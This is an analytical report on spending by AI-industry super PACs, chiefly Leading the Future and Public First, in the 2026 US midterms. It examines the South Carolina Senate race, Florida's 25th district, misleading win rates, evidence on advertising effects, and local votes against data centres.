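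The timing also makes it unlikely that AI money made the race close. Polls were already encouraging for Democrats in mid-September, when American Mission had spent no more than about $1.2 million. It spent the other $3.6 million later, so the industry was mostly reacting to a race that had already tightened. The industry's advertising may have won Graham some votes even as the attacks on its donors lost her others.

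### Why the figures for Graham differ

News reports and trackers gave at least five figures for how much AI groups spent supporting Graham. The figures vary because the sources counted different committees and stopped counting on different dates.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1.1 million | *Data Center Darline*, late September | American Mission |
| $2.3 million | PaidForPolitics, to November 11 | American Mission |
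| $4.5 million | Rouhandeh, October 30 | American Mission and Building the Future, before the last advertisements |
| $4.8 million | Sataua, November 4 | American Mission and Building the Future |
| $5.2 million | Citation Needed, November 22 | The same two, apparently with money spent on Lindsey Graham |

The post-election spending figure is $4,801,981. Building the Future spent $2.51 million of that, which leaves $2.29 million for American Mission, matching PaidForPolitics' count.

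Rouhandeh attributed the $4.5 million to third-quarter filings, but that quarter ended on September 30 and Building the Future did not start advertising until mid-October, so the figure must include 24- and 48-hour reports. The remaining $300,000 probably went to advertising in the last days of the campaign.

Citation Needed's $5.2 million figure probably combines spending on two candidates. American Mission spent $374,286 supporting Lindsey Graham before he died and $4.8 million supporting his sister, Darline Graham, for a total of about $5.2 million. The best figure for Darline Graham alone is $4.8 million.

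### Who paid for Building the Future

At the end of August, Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, announced a super PAC called Building the Future to support candidates who favoured data centres and oppose those who did not. Axios reported at the time that the group was focusing on issues rather than specific races, but all of its spending went to one race.

The public record does not show whose money it was. Citation Needed says the committee has the same backers as the rest of the network, chiefly Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, but lists no donations to it. The committee had reported no receipts by September 30, so the money must have arrived later.

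The post-general report may not show who funded Building the Future's advertisements. If the money came from Build American AI, the report would name only that nonprofit, not its donors. Voters in South Carolina could trace American Mission's advertisements to named investors before they voted, but not Building the Future's, which cost slightly more.

### How far one race tilts the split

Leading the Future has spent $9.5 million supporting Republicans and $3.1 million supporting Democrats since early July. The Republican share is 75 percent, or 60 percent without the $4.8 million for Graham.

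These figures include some late primaries, so the split for the general election alone has to be estimated. Adding Building the Future's spending to Sledge's October count gives a total of $9.9 million for the network. Subtracting Graham's share leaves $5.1 million for all other candidates combined.

The $3.1 million spent for Democrats since July probably includes some primary spending. Think Big spent about $1.0 million on Dan Koh in Massachusetts and Jeremy Moss in Michigan, according to Transformer, and those states held their primaries in September and August. Without that money, general election spending would be $2.1 million for Democrats and $3.0 million for other Republicans. If all $3.1 million went to the general election, the figure for other Republicans would be $2.0 million.

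| Leading the Future's support for candidates | Republican share with Graham | Republican share without Graham |
|---|---|---|
| All spending since early July | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| General election, counting Koh and Moss | 69 percent | 39 percent |
| General election, leaving out Koh and Moss | 79 percent | 59 percent |

The network's general election spending leaned heavily towards Republicans because of Graham. Without that race, the estimate ranges from a modest Democratic lean to a modest Republican one. It does not cover the last week of the campaign, and it would change if a payment had the wrong election label. For example, Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows that American Mission labelled $252,901 for Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma, as general election money as early as July 2.

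Other safeguards groups offset the Republican lean. Rouhandeh found that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Most of this money came from Tomorrow Together, which supports only Democrats. Across both sides, roughly $7 million to $8 million of general election spending helped Republicans and $10 million to $11 million helped Democrats. A few mislabelled payments could account for most of the difference.

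### Is Leading the Future bipartisan?

Leading the Future presents itself as a bipartisan group that supports "pro-innovation" candidates. Consistent with that description, it had given each of its two party arms $20 million by the end of June. The arms also spent almost the same amount, with $18.5 million from Think Big and $18.8 million from American Mission and Building the Future together.

But Think Big spent 44 percent of its money attacking a Democrat, while the network spent nothing against Republicans. Republicans received 65 percent of supportive spending over the whole cycle, or 57 percent without Citation Needed's $5.2 million for the two Grahams.

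The network also supported more Republicans, about twice as many as the 16 Democrats Think Big supported. But the average Democrat received about $660,000, while the average Republican other than Graham received about $425,000.

Many of these candidates were running in primaries for safe seats. In April, for instance, the network pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans facing primary challengers in reliably Republican districts, according to Fox News. Such spending can give the industry a friendlier Republican without taking a seat from Democrats. The network's claim to be bipartisan is accurate in that it seriously supported candidates in both parties, though it did not treat the parties equally.

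### Why the network backed Graham

A preference for Republicans is one possible reason. On Newsweek's scorecard, which runs from one for sceptics to five for boosters, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. A group that wants more data centres will find more allies among Republicans even if it does not care which party governs.

If the network had wanted a Republican Senate for its own sake, however, it should have spent in other close races. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted was the safeguards groups' main target and was trailing in the polls. Leading the Future had more than $20 million available but did not spend in the race.

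Rouhandeh attributes the spending to an industry "desperate to maintain allies in an increasingly hostile climate". The timing of the payments supports this. American Mission had backed Lindsey Graham and then his sister, Darline Graham, while the seat looked safe, as it usually does with likely winners. But about three-quarters of the money for her came after late September, when she was in trouble. By then Democrats were also attacking her for being close to the AI industry. If the network had abandoned her, other politicians would have learned that its support was politically damaging and unreliable.

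The money could also have been meant to reward Republicans for supporting preemption. Trump, who wanted preemption, had chosen Graham and campaigned for her. Leading the Future had annoyed the White House by supporting Democrats, so helping her would have been a way to make amends. No document or statement shows that this was the motive. Graham had no record on preemption to reward, and the committee that spent the most on her was set up to promote data centres.

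Of the three explanations, an attempt to save a vulnerable ally best fits the timing and the choice of race. It also fits Graham's one clear position on AI.

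## Rival AI groups in Florida's 25th district

In Florida's 25th congressional district, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First's Republican arm backed the Republican challenger, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won on November 3. But the two networks spent nearly all their reported money in the district before the August primaries, when Moskowitz and Singer were running against members of their own parties.

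### A district drawn for Republicans

Florida's Republican legislature approved a new congressional map in 2026 at the urging of Governor Ron DeSantis. According to WLRN's *Congressman Jared Moskowitz declares he will run in the new 25th district* (2026), the map made the 25th easier for a Republican to win. The district runs along the Atlantic coast from Delray Beach and Boca Raton to parts of Fort Lauderdale, Hollywood and Miami Beach.

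Ballotpedia's *Moskowitz, Singer compete in Florida's redrawn 25th Congressional District* (2026) quotes analysts at the forecaster Inside Elections, who said mapmakers formed the district from "leftover pieces" after packing Democratic voters into three others. Only 46 percent of its residents came from the old 23rd district, which Moskowitz represented, so most of its voters had never had him on their ballot for Congress.

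Trump carried the area by 54.2 percent to 45.0 percent in 2024, a margin that would normally make a seat lean Republican, but the major forecasters called it a toss-up in August. The president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm, and Moskowitz had won his old district by about five points in a year when Trump won Florida easily. Party registration was also close, at 32.9 percent Republican, 31.2 percent Democratic and 35.9 percent independent, according to WUSF's *Congressman Jared Moskowitz declares he will run in the new 25th district* (2026).

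Moskowitz, a former state legislator, ran Florida's emergency management agency under DeSantis before entering Congress. Singer was mayor of Boca Raton from 2018 until March 2026, when he reached the term limit. He is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump.

### The Republican primary

Defending Our Values PAC, Public First's Republican arm, chose Singer in July as one of the first two beneficiaries of its $15 million project for Republicans. A person familiar with the group's plans told Fox News that it saw the seat as important to keeping the Republican House majority (*Two House races take center stage*, 2026). The article calls these the group's first campaign investments, but the committee had already supported Republicans in Texas.

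The committee's first reported payment in the district was $23,873 on July 22 for mailers naming Singer. A second FEC filing added two more payments for mailers, one naming Singer and the other a rival, Dan Franzese, bringing the committee's total for the race to $32,654. By early August, the total had reached $1.48 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

The table combines that committee's final figures from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* with the spending for Moskowitz reported in *Super PACs Pour Money Into Frankel, Moskowitz Re-Election Campaigns* (Colton, 2026).

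| Committee | Position | Amount | Dates | Known types of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending Our Values (Public First) | For Singer | $857,426 | From July 22 | Mailers |
| Defending Our Values (Public First) | Against Franzese | $740,265 | From July 24 | Mailers |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | For Moskowitz | More than $300,000 | By August 11 | Digital advertisements, text messages |

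Singer won the nomination on August 18 with less than a third of the vote. The Florida Department of State's *2026 Primary Election* (2026) gives these results:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Singer | 11,896 | 31.4 percent |
| George Moraitis | 10,384 | 27.4 percent |
| Dan Franzese | 9,711 | 25.6 percent |
| Joe Kaufman | 4,701 | 12.4 percent |
| Raven Harrison | 1,193 | 3.1 percent |

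Moraitis would have won if about 760 of Singer's voters had switched to him. Defending Our Values spent $1.6 million on the contest, or about $42 per ballot cast, so its advertising could easily have made the difference. Some of that money could also have been wasted, because almost half of it went to attacks on Franzese, who finished third. Some voters who turned against Franzese may have gone to Moraitis, who did best in Broward County, where he led Singer by 12 points.

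The candidates' own quarrel was about Franzese's move from New York to Florida, not AI. Singer criticised the move, although as mayor he had run nearly $100,000 of taxpayer-funded advertising in New York City urging people to move to Boca Raton, according to the Washington Examiner's *A Florida House candidate used taxpayer money* (2026).

### The Democratic primary

Moskowitz faced Oliver Larkin, a 34-year-old union organiser and member of the Democratic Socialists of America. Axios' *Tuesday's primary* (2026) described the contest as a test between the party's pro-Israel establishment and its anti-Zionist left. Bustos and Gillespie's *Democrat Oliver Larkin blasts Rep. Jared Moskowitz as 'DeSantis Democrat'* (2026) reported that one of Larkin's advertisements accused Moskowitz of selling voters out for a cheque from "Elon Musk's corporate PAC".

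Think Big put money into the race when it seemed the result might be close. An August 5 poll for Larkin's campaign had Moskowitz ahead by two points, with 22 percent undecided. *A Democratic Socialist Aims to Oust a Top AIPAC Beneficiary in Florida* (Sledge, 2026) reported that a poll for Moskowitz's campaign showed him far ahead.

Moskowitz won by 64 percent to 36, according to Jewish Insider's *Florida voters reject political extremes* (2026). Spending $300,000 on digital advertising and text messages is unlikely to have produced a 28-point margin, and Think Big was only one of several groups helping him. New Democrat Majority, a PAC linked to the party's pro-business centrists in Congress, had recently spent $250,000 on advertisements for him.

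### Little AI money after August

The day before the primaries, Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, described the two networks as competing in the 25th district. The networks had backed candidates who could face each other in the general election, but their ads were still aimed at different primaries. Neither reported spending against the other's candidate.

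AI groups spent little, if anything, on the general election. Defending Our Values had spent $764,854 supporting Singer by early August and $857,426 by the end of the campaign, so it spent at most $92,572 on the general election. Some of that $92,572 probably paid for advertising in the last days of the primary.

Transformer's figures are undated but appear to cover the whole campaign. Its amounts for all the committee's candidates total $7.88 million, close to the $7.9 million that remains for the network's Republican arm in PaidForPolitics' count through November 11. Citation Needed's figures, which run to October 22, show the same amount for Singer as Transformer's, so the committee seems to have spent nothing more for him in the last two weeks of the campaign.

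This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the seat mattered for control of the House. If that had been the main reason for backing Singer, the time to spend would have been the autumn, when he was running against a Democrat. The most likely explanation is that Public First was short of money by then.

Leading the Future still had money, but by Sledge's count, the only contested race it had spent on by October 26 was in South Carolina. That would rule out general election spending for Moskowitz up to then, unless the ratings Sledge used no longer counted the Florida seat as contested. Rouhandeh reports that, as of late October, Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat who had received more than $1 million from pro-development groups, which would limit Moskowitz's total to $1 million.

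### Do the candidates' records explain the choices?

On party alone, each network picked the less likely candidate, since Republicans in Congress are generally friendlier to data centres than Democrats.

The candidates' public records do little to explain this. Moskowitz launched his bid for the new seat by talking about the cost of living and antisemitism. WLRN's *In battleground FL-25, Rep. Jared Moskowitz kicks off TV ad* (2026) reported that his first television advertisement of the autumn was about school safety legislation that followed the 2018 shooting at his old high school. *GOP's Singer 'very prepared' to oust Dem Moskowitz in toss-up Florida race* (Mack, 2026) reported that Singer attacked Moskowitz over Israel and his ties to the Democratic Party. Coverage of the race does not report either man's position on preemption, safety testing or data centres.

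Moskowitz voted against the 2025 budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. But no House Democrat voted for that bill, so his vote is weak evidence of his views on AI.

Singer's general outlook seems closer to Leading the Future's than to Public First's, so Public First would need some other reason to trust him. His website said he had removed "harmful red tape" for local businesses and would work with Trump, who wants preemption.

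Insurance Journal reports that another Florida Republican, Representative Byron Donalds, gave his views on AI in private conversations and questionnaires. If Singer and Moskowitz did the same, each network could have known far more about its candidate's views than the public did.

The choices also make more sense one primary at a time. Think Big was choosing between Moskowitz and a democratic socialist who wanted to end corporate influence in the Democratic Party. Leading the Future made a similar choice in California when it backed Representative Jimmy Gomez. Defending Our Values was choosing among five Republicans, and it could prefer Singer to Franzese without thinking Singer was better on AI than Moskowitz.

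Each network needs allies in both parties, which gives it another reason to back candidates who do not fit the usual pattern. By August, the two networks were supporting some of the same people in Oklahoma and New Jersey, according to Insurance Journal.

### Florida's own dispute over AI rules

Florida is one of the few states where a Republican governor has led the push for AI regulation. Ron DeSantis backed an "AI Bill of Rights", but it failed in the state legislature in 2026. Trump wants a light national standard instead, so Florida Republicans who take a position on state AI laws risk disagreeing with either DeSantis or Trump.

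Because of that division, Public First could present safeguards to Republican voters as a defence of Florida against Washington, without sounding like Democrats. Donalds and Senator Ashley Moody, two of the other Republicans in its July project, are also from Florida.

Both networks spent far more on Donalds's campaign for governor than on the 25th district. By August 17, each had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him, according to figures from the advertising tracker AdImpact published in Insurance Journal. Leading the Future's advertisements promoted Trump's endorsement of Donalds and did not mention AI. Public First Action's advertisements praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from harm by AI.

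Donalds had given both sides grounds for hope. He privately endorsed a light federal standard, which Leading the Future wants, but he also agreed with DeSantis that states need to protect children. His wife, the conservative activist Erika Donalds, said in August that Washington should "get out of the way" of AI companies. His spokesman said Donalds answered only to the people of Florida.

Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, offered a simpler explanation for the overlap, saying the networks "agree money gets you in the room". Donalds was well ahead in the polls and won the Republican nomination on August 18. Supporting him was a fairly safe investment for a network that wanted a hearing from Florida's next governor, even if he later disappointed it on policy.

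Leading the Future was also trying to influence Florida's legislature, where DeSantis's proposal had failed. It endorsed Republican candidates for legislative seats in eight states, including Florida, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### How large the AI money was

The two networks' known spending in the 25th district comes to about $1.9 million, roughly a fifth of what the Moskowitz and Singer campaigns raised between them. Moskowitz's campaign raised $5.7 million and Singer's raised $3.3 million, according to WhoFundsMyRep's *Does Jared Moskowitz Take AIPAC Money?*.

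The AI groups' spending was much more important to Singer than to Moskowitz. Singer had raised about $2 million by July 29, and in the weeks around that date Defending Our Values spent $1.6 million supporting him or attacking Franzese. Moskowitz also had help from pro-Israel committees, which provided $1.3 million to his campaign for the new seat, more than four times what Think Big is known to have spent by August 11.

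These comparisons leave out party committees and their allied super PACs, which usually spend heavily in toss-up House races. The AI groups' share of total spending in the district was therefore smaller, and probably negligible in the autumn.

### What Moskowitz's win can show

Moskowitz won in a district that Trump had carried by nine points, but he was the incumbent, Democrats won control of the House that year, and his campaign had raised $2.4 million more than Singer's. Those advantages would explain his win even without help from Leading the Future.

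The result also cannot show that Leading the Future's advertising worked better than Public First's. The two networks advertised to different voters in August, and both networks' candidates won their primaries. A single race cannot show how Moskowitz or Singer would have done without AI money, so a fair comparison would need many similar districts, some with AI money and some without. If AI money changed anything in the 25th district, it was most likely the outcome of the Republican primary, which was decided by 1,512 votes and on which a committee spent $1.6 million.

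## What the money achieved

AI money probably changed few election results, and the most likely cases are in primaries. Almost all the candidates Leading the Future supported in close races lost on November 3. Public First had already spent more than half its money on Alex Bores, who lost in June. But most of the two groups' general election spending backed winners, according to one tracker.

### How the candidates fared

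Both networks backed candidates who won nominations. Leading the Future's winning candidates included Chris Gober in Texas and Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who also had support from crypto groups. Public First's included Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Scott Singer in Florida.

Public First's record looks much worse when measured by dollars instead of candidates. Its super PACs spent $15.0 million of their $26.8 million, or 56 percent, supporting Bores, who lost. The same measure makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was. The $8.2 million it spent against Bores, almost a quarter of its total, counts as a success even though the winner had co-sponsored the same AI law.

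Sataua's tally for Fortune covered the most competitive November races. Stan noted that most of the Republicans in that tally lost, whichever network had backed them. The table combines Sataua's results with those in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and with spending figures from PaidForPolitics. The table is incomplete, and its amounts cover the whole cycle, so they include some primary advertising.

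| Race | Network | Position | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
| Arizona, 1st district | Leading the Future | For Jay Feely (R) | $616,000 | Feely lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Flint lost by about 6 points |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Buckhout lost by about 3 points |
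| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won by 5.1 points |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First | For Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | For Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Ricketts won by 6.6 points |

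Feely's race was still too close to call the day after the vote. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that all five candidates Guardrails Alliance opposed, including Feely, had lost by November 6.

Wired concluded that the Leading the Future network had not really affected the midterms. According to Stan's summary of that article, the group launched with around $100 million, about ten times what it spent on the general election. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) cites Wired in judging that committees favouring data centres had "little to show" for their money.

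### How safe seats inflate a win rate

PaidForPolitics measures success by the share of general election money that backed the winner. In races with a declared winner by mid-November, 69 percent of the $6.8 million from Leading the Future's side backed the winner, compared with 77 percent of the $1.1 million from Public First's side.

These percentages would mean more if the candidates had started with even chances. If a group backs ten candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning, about nine will win even if no voter sees its advertisements.

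The crypto industry's results show how large the distortion can be. A spokesman for Fairshake said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent had gone to backing losing candidates.

Leading the Future's record looks even worse without the safe seats. Only 4 percent of the money it spent on the five candidates in the table went to a winner. The figure for Public First is 32 percent, counting Evans's defeat as a success.

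### How much of the losing money was Graham's

Leading the Future's 4 percent figure depends heavily on South Carolina. Its 69 percent figure does too, because PaidForPolitics leaves out the $2.5 million that Building the Future spent on Graham.

By PaidForPolitics' count, $2.1 million of $6.8 million, or 31 percent, backed losing candidates. The $2.5 million that Building the Future spent on Graham raises that to $4.6 million. American Mission, the network's older Republican arm, spent another $2.3 million on Graham, but some of that paid for the August runoff. An early count that covered the runoff and the start of the general election campaign put American Mission's spending at $1.2 million, so at least $1.1 million must have gone to the general election. Graham therefore accounts for at least $3.6 million, or 78 percent, of the money that backed losing candidates, and possibly all $4.6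 million.

| Leading the Future's general election money | Behind winners | Behind losers | Winning share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As PaidForPolitics counts it | $4.7 million | $2.1 million | 69 percent |
| With Building the Future | $4.7 million | $4.6 million | 50 percent |
| With Building the Future, but without Graham | $4.7 million | At most $1.0 million | At least 82 percent |

One network's win rate can be 4 percent, 50 percent, or more than 82 percent, depending on which races are counted, and none of these figures measures how much its advertising affected the results.

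Public First's 77 percent is even less reliable because it is based on only about $850,000 spent backing winners and $250,000 backing losers. Marques alone received $960,000, so PaidForPolitics cannot have included him. White describes that money as primary spending, but the Citation Needed tracker lists it as general election money. If the tracker is right, the winning share falls to about 41 percent.

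### A bad year for Republicans

Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). It was the party's best result since Watergate by some metrics, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026).

A candidate's party predicts the results in the table better than the source of the AI money does. The Republican lost in seven of the eight races, whether Leading the Future or Public First paid for the ads. The exception was Nebraska, where Ricketts faced an independent and had $13.5 million in support from Fairshake.

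The swing also defeated all four Republican Senate candidates backed by Alliance for a Better Future, a smaller conservative group that Gage describes as an ally of Leading the Future. By White's figures, the Alliance spent about $2 million on the four races, mostly on Mike Rogers in Michigan and Susan Collins in Maine.

A swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future also backed. Guardrails Alliance campaigned against Gomez, and by Gage's count all of its targets lost. His opponent was a democratic socialist, and anger at the Democratic establishment might have caused his defeat.

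The safeguards side's best record should be read with the same caution. In *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) called it striking that Tomorrow Together had won all six of its races. But that super PAC attacked only Republicans, in a year when Republicans were losing seats they had held for decades. Its victory in Kansas, where Democrats had not won a Senate election since 1932, is more surprising than the others, but the swing against Republicans also reached states where the group spent nothing.

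Public First nevertheless claimed victory, calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is a fair description of how the industry's candidates did in close races, but a weaker claim about Public First's own spending, since Singer, Marques and Bores all lost.

Before the vote, Leading the Future had set a different goal of building what its spokesman called a "deep bench" of allies. By that standard, the $4.7 million spent supporting winners was not wasted, even if they would have won anyway, but its value depends on what they do in office.

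### What advertising can do

Political scientists have tested campaign advertising by randomly assigning some voters to receive a message and comparing their choices with those of voters who did not receive it. These experiments avoid the problem of groups choosing to back likely winners.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 such field experiments. The best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls or visits, so the result is weaker evidence about television. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where people cannot simply follow their party.

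*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on video advertisements, conducted with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Seeing an advertisement moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

However, presidential candidates are unusually well known. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared results from 2000 to 2018 and found that advertising had much larger effects in races further down the ballot. Advertising for a House candidate few voters know should therefore have a larger effect than these presidential experiments suggest.

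As a rough calculation, an effect that switches 0.7 percent of voters from one candidate to the other moves the margin by 1.4 points. That is less than half the margin in any of the November races in the table with a known result, but more than the one point by which Foushee won her primary, after Public First had spent $1.6 million on her. Singer won his primary by four points, so changing that result would take an effect about three times as large, which is plausible in a Republican primary with five candidates and no incumbent.

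The calculation is only a guide. Real campaigns repeat the same advertisement, which may add to its effect, but opposing advertisements cancel some of that effect, and the effects of both fade. Foushee was also an incumbent, so she may have had other advantages that mattered more.

Still, the research and the margins suggest that AI money had its best chance of deciding a race in the primaries. Foushee's seat is the clearest example of one it may have decided, because her district is safely Democratic. If Public First's money did decide her primary, it kept a sitting member in Congress rather than adding a new supporter of safeguards. Singer's nomination is the other strong possibility, but he then lost to Moskowitz.

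### Did the threat work?

Leading the Future could have lost elections and still succeeded if its money had frightened legislators. Its model was the crypto group Fairshake's success in 2024. The Argument reports that Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio alone, and that defeats like his probably made other candidates hesitate to oppose crypto.

There are signs that AI money had a similar effect on some Democrats. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". The warning shows that someone expected politicians to be afraid. To show that it worked, researchers would need to find bills that legislators dropped or votes that changed, which is difficult because legislators who stay silent leave little evidence.

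Some politicians spoke up anyway. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, kept campaigning on AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill. He also criticized the money from AI super PACs and tech oligarchs in his race, and in June he won the primary for a state Senate seat. Axios concluded from that month's primaries that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic". But a few such wins don't show how many other politicians gave way, because those who stayed silent are harder to find.

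Leading the Future also seems to have lost confidence in the threat of attacks. After the New York primary, an anonymous person familiar with the network's strategy said it was unlikely to run another attack campaign like the one against Bores, according to a news article on the website of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws. The network attacked nobody else for the rest of the year.

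Fairshake's threat weakened too. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million in 2026 to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, far more than in 2024, but he won. Legislators considering an AI bill now have a recent example of a candidate who withstood heavy industry spending, although few can expect a national swing to help them as it helped Brown.

### Access to the winners

Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that campaign spending "really helps shape who is at the table" when legislators write new laws. A network that backs dozens of winners, most of them in safe seats, should have some allies in the next Congress.

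Nobody can measure that effect from campaign money alone, because the companies also pay lobbyists. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Issue One. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly double. If a committee chair meets an AI executive in 2027, the reason could be a super PAC's advertisements, years of lobbying or the company's importance.

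Support from a super PAC does not guarantee that a candidate will vote as the PAC wants. Leading the Future, for example, backed Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

### AI as an election issue

Bores, who lost the New York race, told The Intercept that the spending on it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He has reason to see some good in the race, but events in Illinois support his claim. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups ran advertisements in the state's March primaries that seldom referred to their industries, yet the groups' involvement still became a heated issue.

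In a November NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This result is not directly comparable with a June poll in which the polling firm Blue Rose ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, because Blue Rose ranked issues against one another, whereas a voter in the exit poll could call several issues major. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more voters gave that answer about corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

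The 56 percent figure also combines AI with data centres, and someone worried about an electricity bill may have no view on safety tests for advanced models. In July, Axios found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Hashim similarly wrote after the election that AI had not seemed to decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

The super PACs were probably a minor cause of AI's rise as an issue. Most voters encounter the industry through their utility bills, their work or a nearby building site. Adam Mahoney's report on the ballot measures, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), cites Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, who said that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on doors.

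### The data centre ballot measures

Voters had their most direct say on the industry in local ballot measures. Ten states had a total of 41 measures to restrict data centre construction in some way, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

Published counts differ slightly. Mahoney counts nearly 40 measures in the same number of states, while Ruddock refers to 13 states, perhaps because that count includes other kinds of measure. All the sources agree that the industry lost almost everywhere.

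By Mahoney's figures, 77 percent of voters across all the measures rejected data centre development. In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio helped ten cities and villages put restrictions on large data centres into their charters. All ten measures passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

Ohio was also one of the states where Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, campaigned in favour of data centres. Ruddock says it "went big" there, citing an analysis by the news site DeSmog that found at least $2.54 million of television advertising. Experiments suggest that advertising works best in contests like these, where voters have no party label to follow. The campaign was general and may not have targeted the ten places that voted, but it did not make data centres popular enough to win there.

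The results are good evidence that people do not want large data centres built near them, even in places that usually vote Republican. They are weaker evidence of opinion across the whole country, because citizens' petitions started more than half of the measures, and people organise petitions where a project has already made them angry.

The votes are weak evidence of how people want governments to regulate AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the voters' main concerns as electricity costs, land use and local control. People can have these concerns without having an opinion on safety testing, liability or chatbots for children. Residents of a town that bans data centres can still use models that run in another state. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) warns that regulating AI is harder than banning data centres,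 because the companies can build elsewhere.

The closest link between the measures and the two networks' dispute is the question of which level of government should decide. People who voted for local control over buildings may also object if the federal government overrides their state's AI laws. But the measures did not cover preemption, and many people want local control over land and national rules for products.

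The local votes may affect the pace of AI development more than any race the super PACs entered. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the day after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data centre capacity. That estimate reflects the election of new governors as well as the ballot measures. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine had called for a pause in construction.

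### The new Congress

Several new senators also campaigned against data centres. James Talarico of Texas wants to end a state sales tax exemption for them that may soon cost about $3.3 billion. Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan supports a local moratorium and federal regulation of the industry. Voters can learn more from these positions about the senators' views on construction and tax breaks than about their views on preemption, the issue on which the super PACs most wanted to influence Congress.

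Preemption has still become harder to pass. Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to override state AI laws, because Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote. Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

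The safeguards groups can take little credit for this change. AI groups on both sides accounted for less than 1 percent of outside spending on the general election, far too little to decide control of Congress. Opposition to preemption also predates the super PACs, since the Senate voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws weeks before Leading the Future launched. Explaining the vote, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that people want AI "but they want to be protected from abuse" (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

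Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 regulating the most advanced models, and thinks President Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future's allies could still influence the bill's contents. Hashim estimated that Democrats would likely hold up to 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. They could ask for limits on state laws in return, and Leading the Future has spent more than a year supporting Republicans who might do so.
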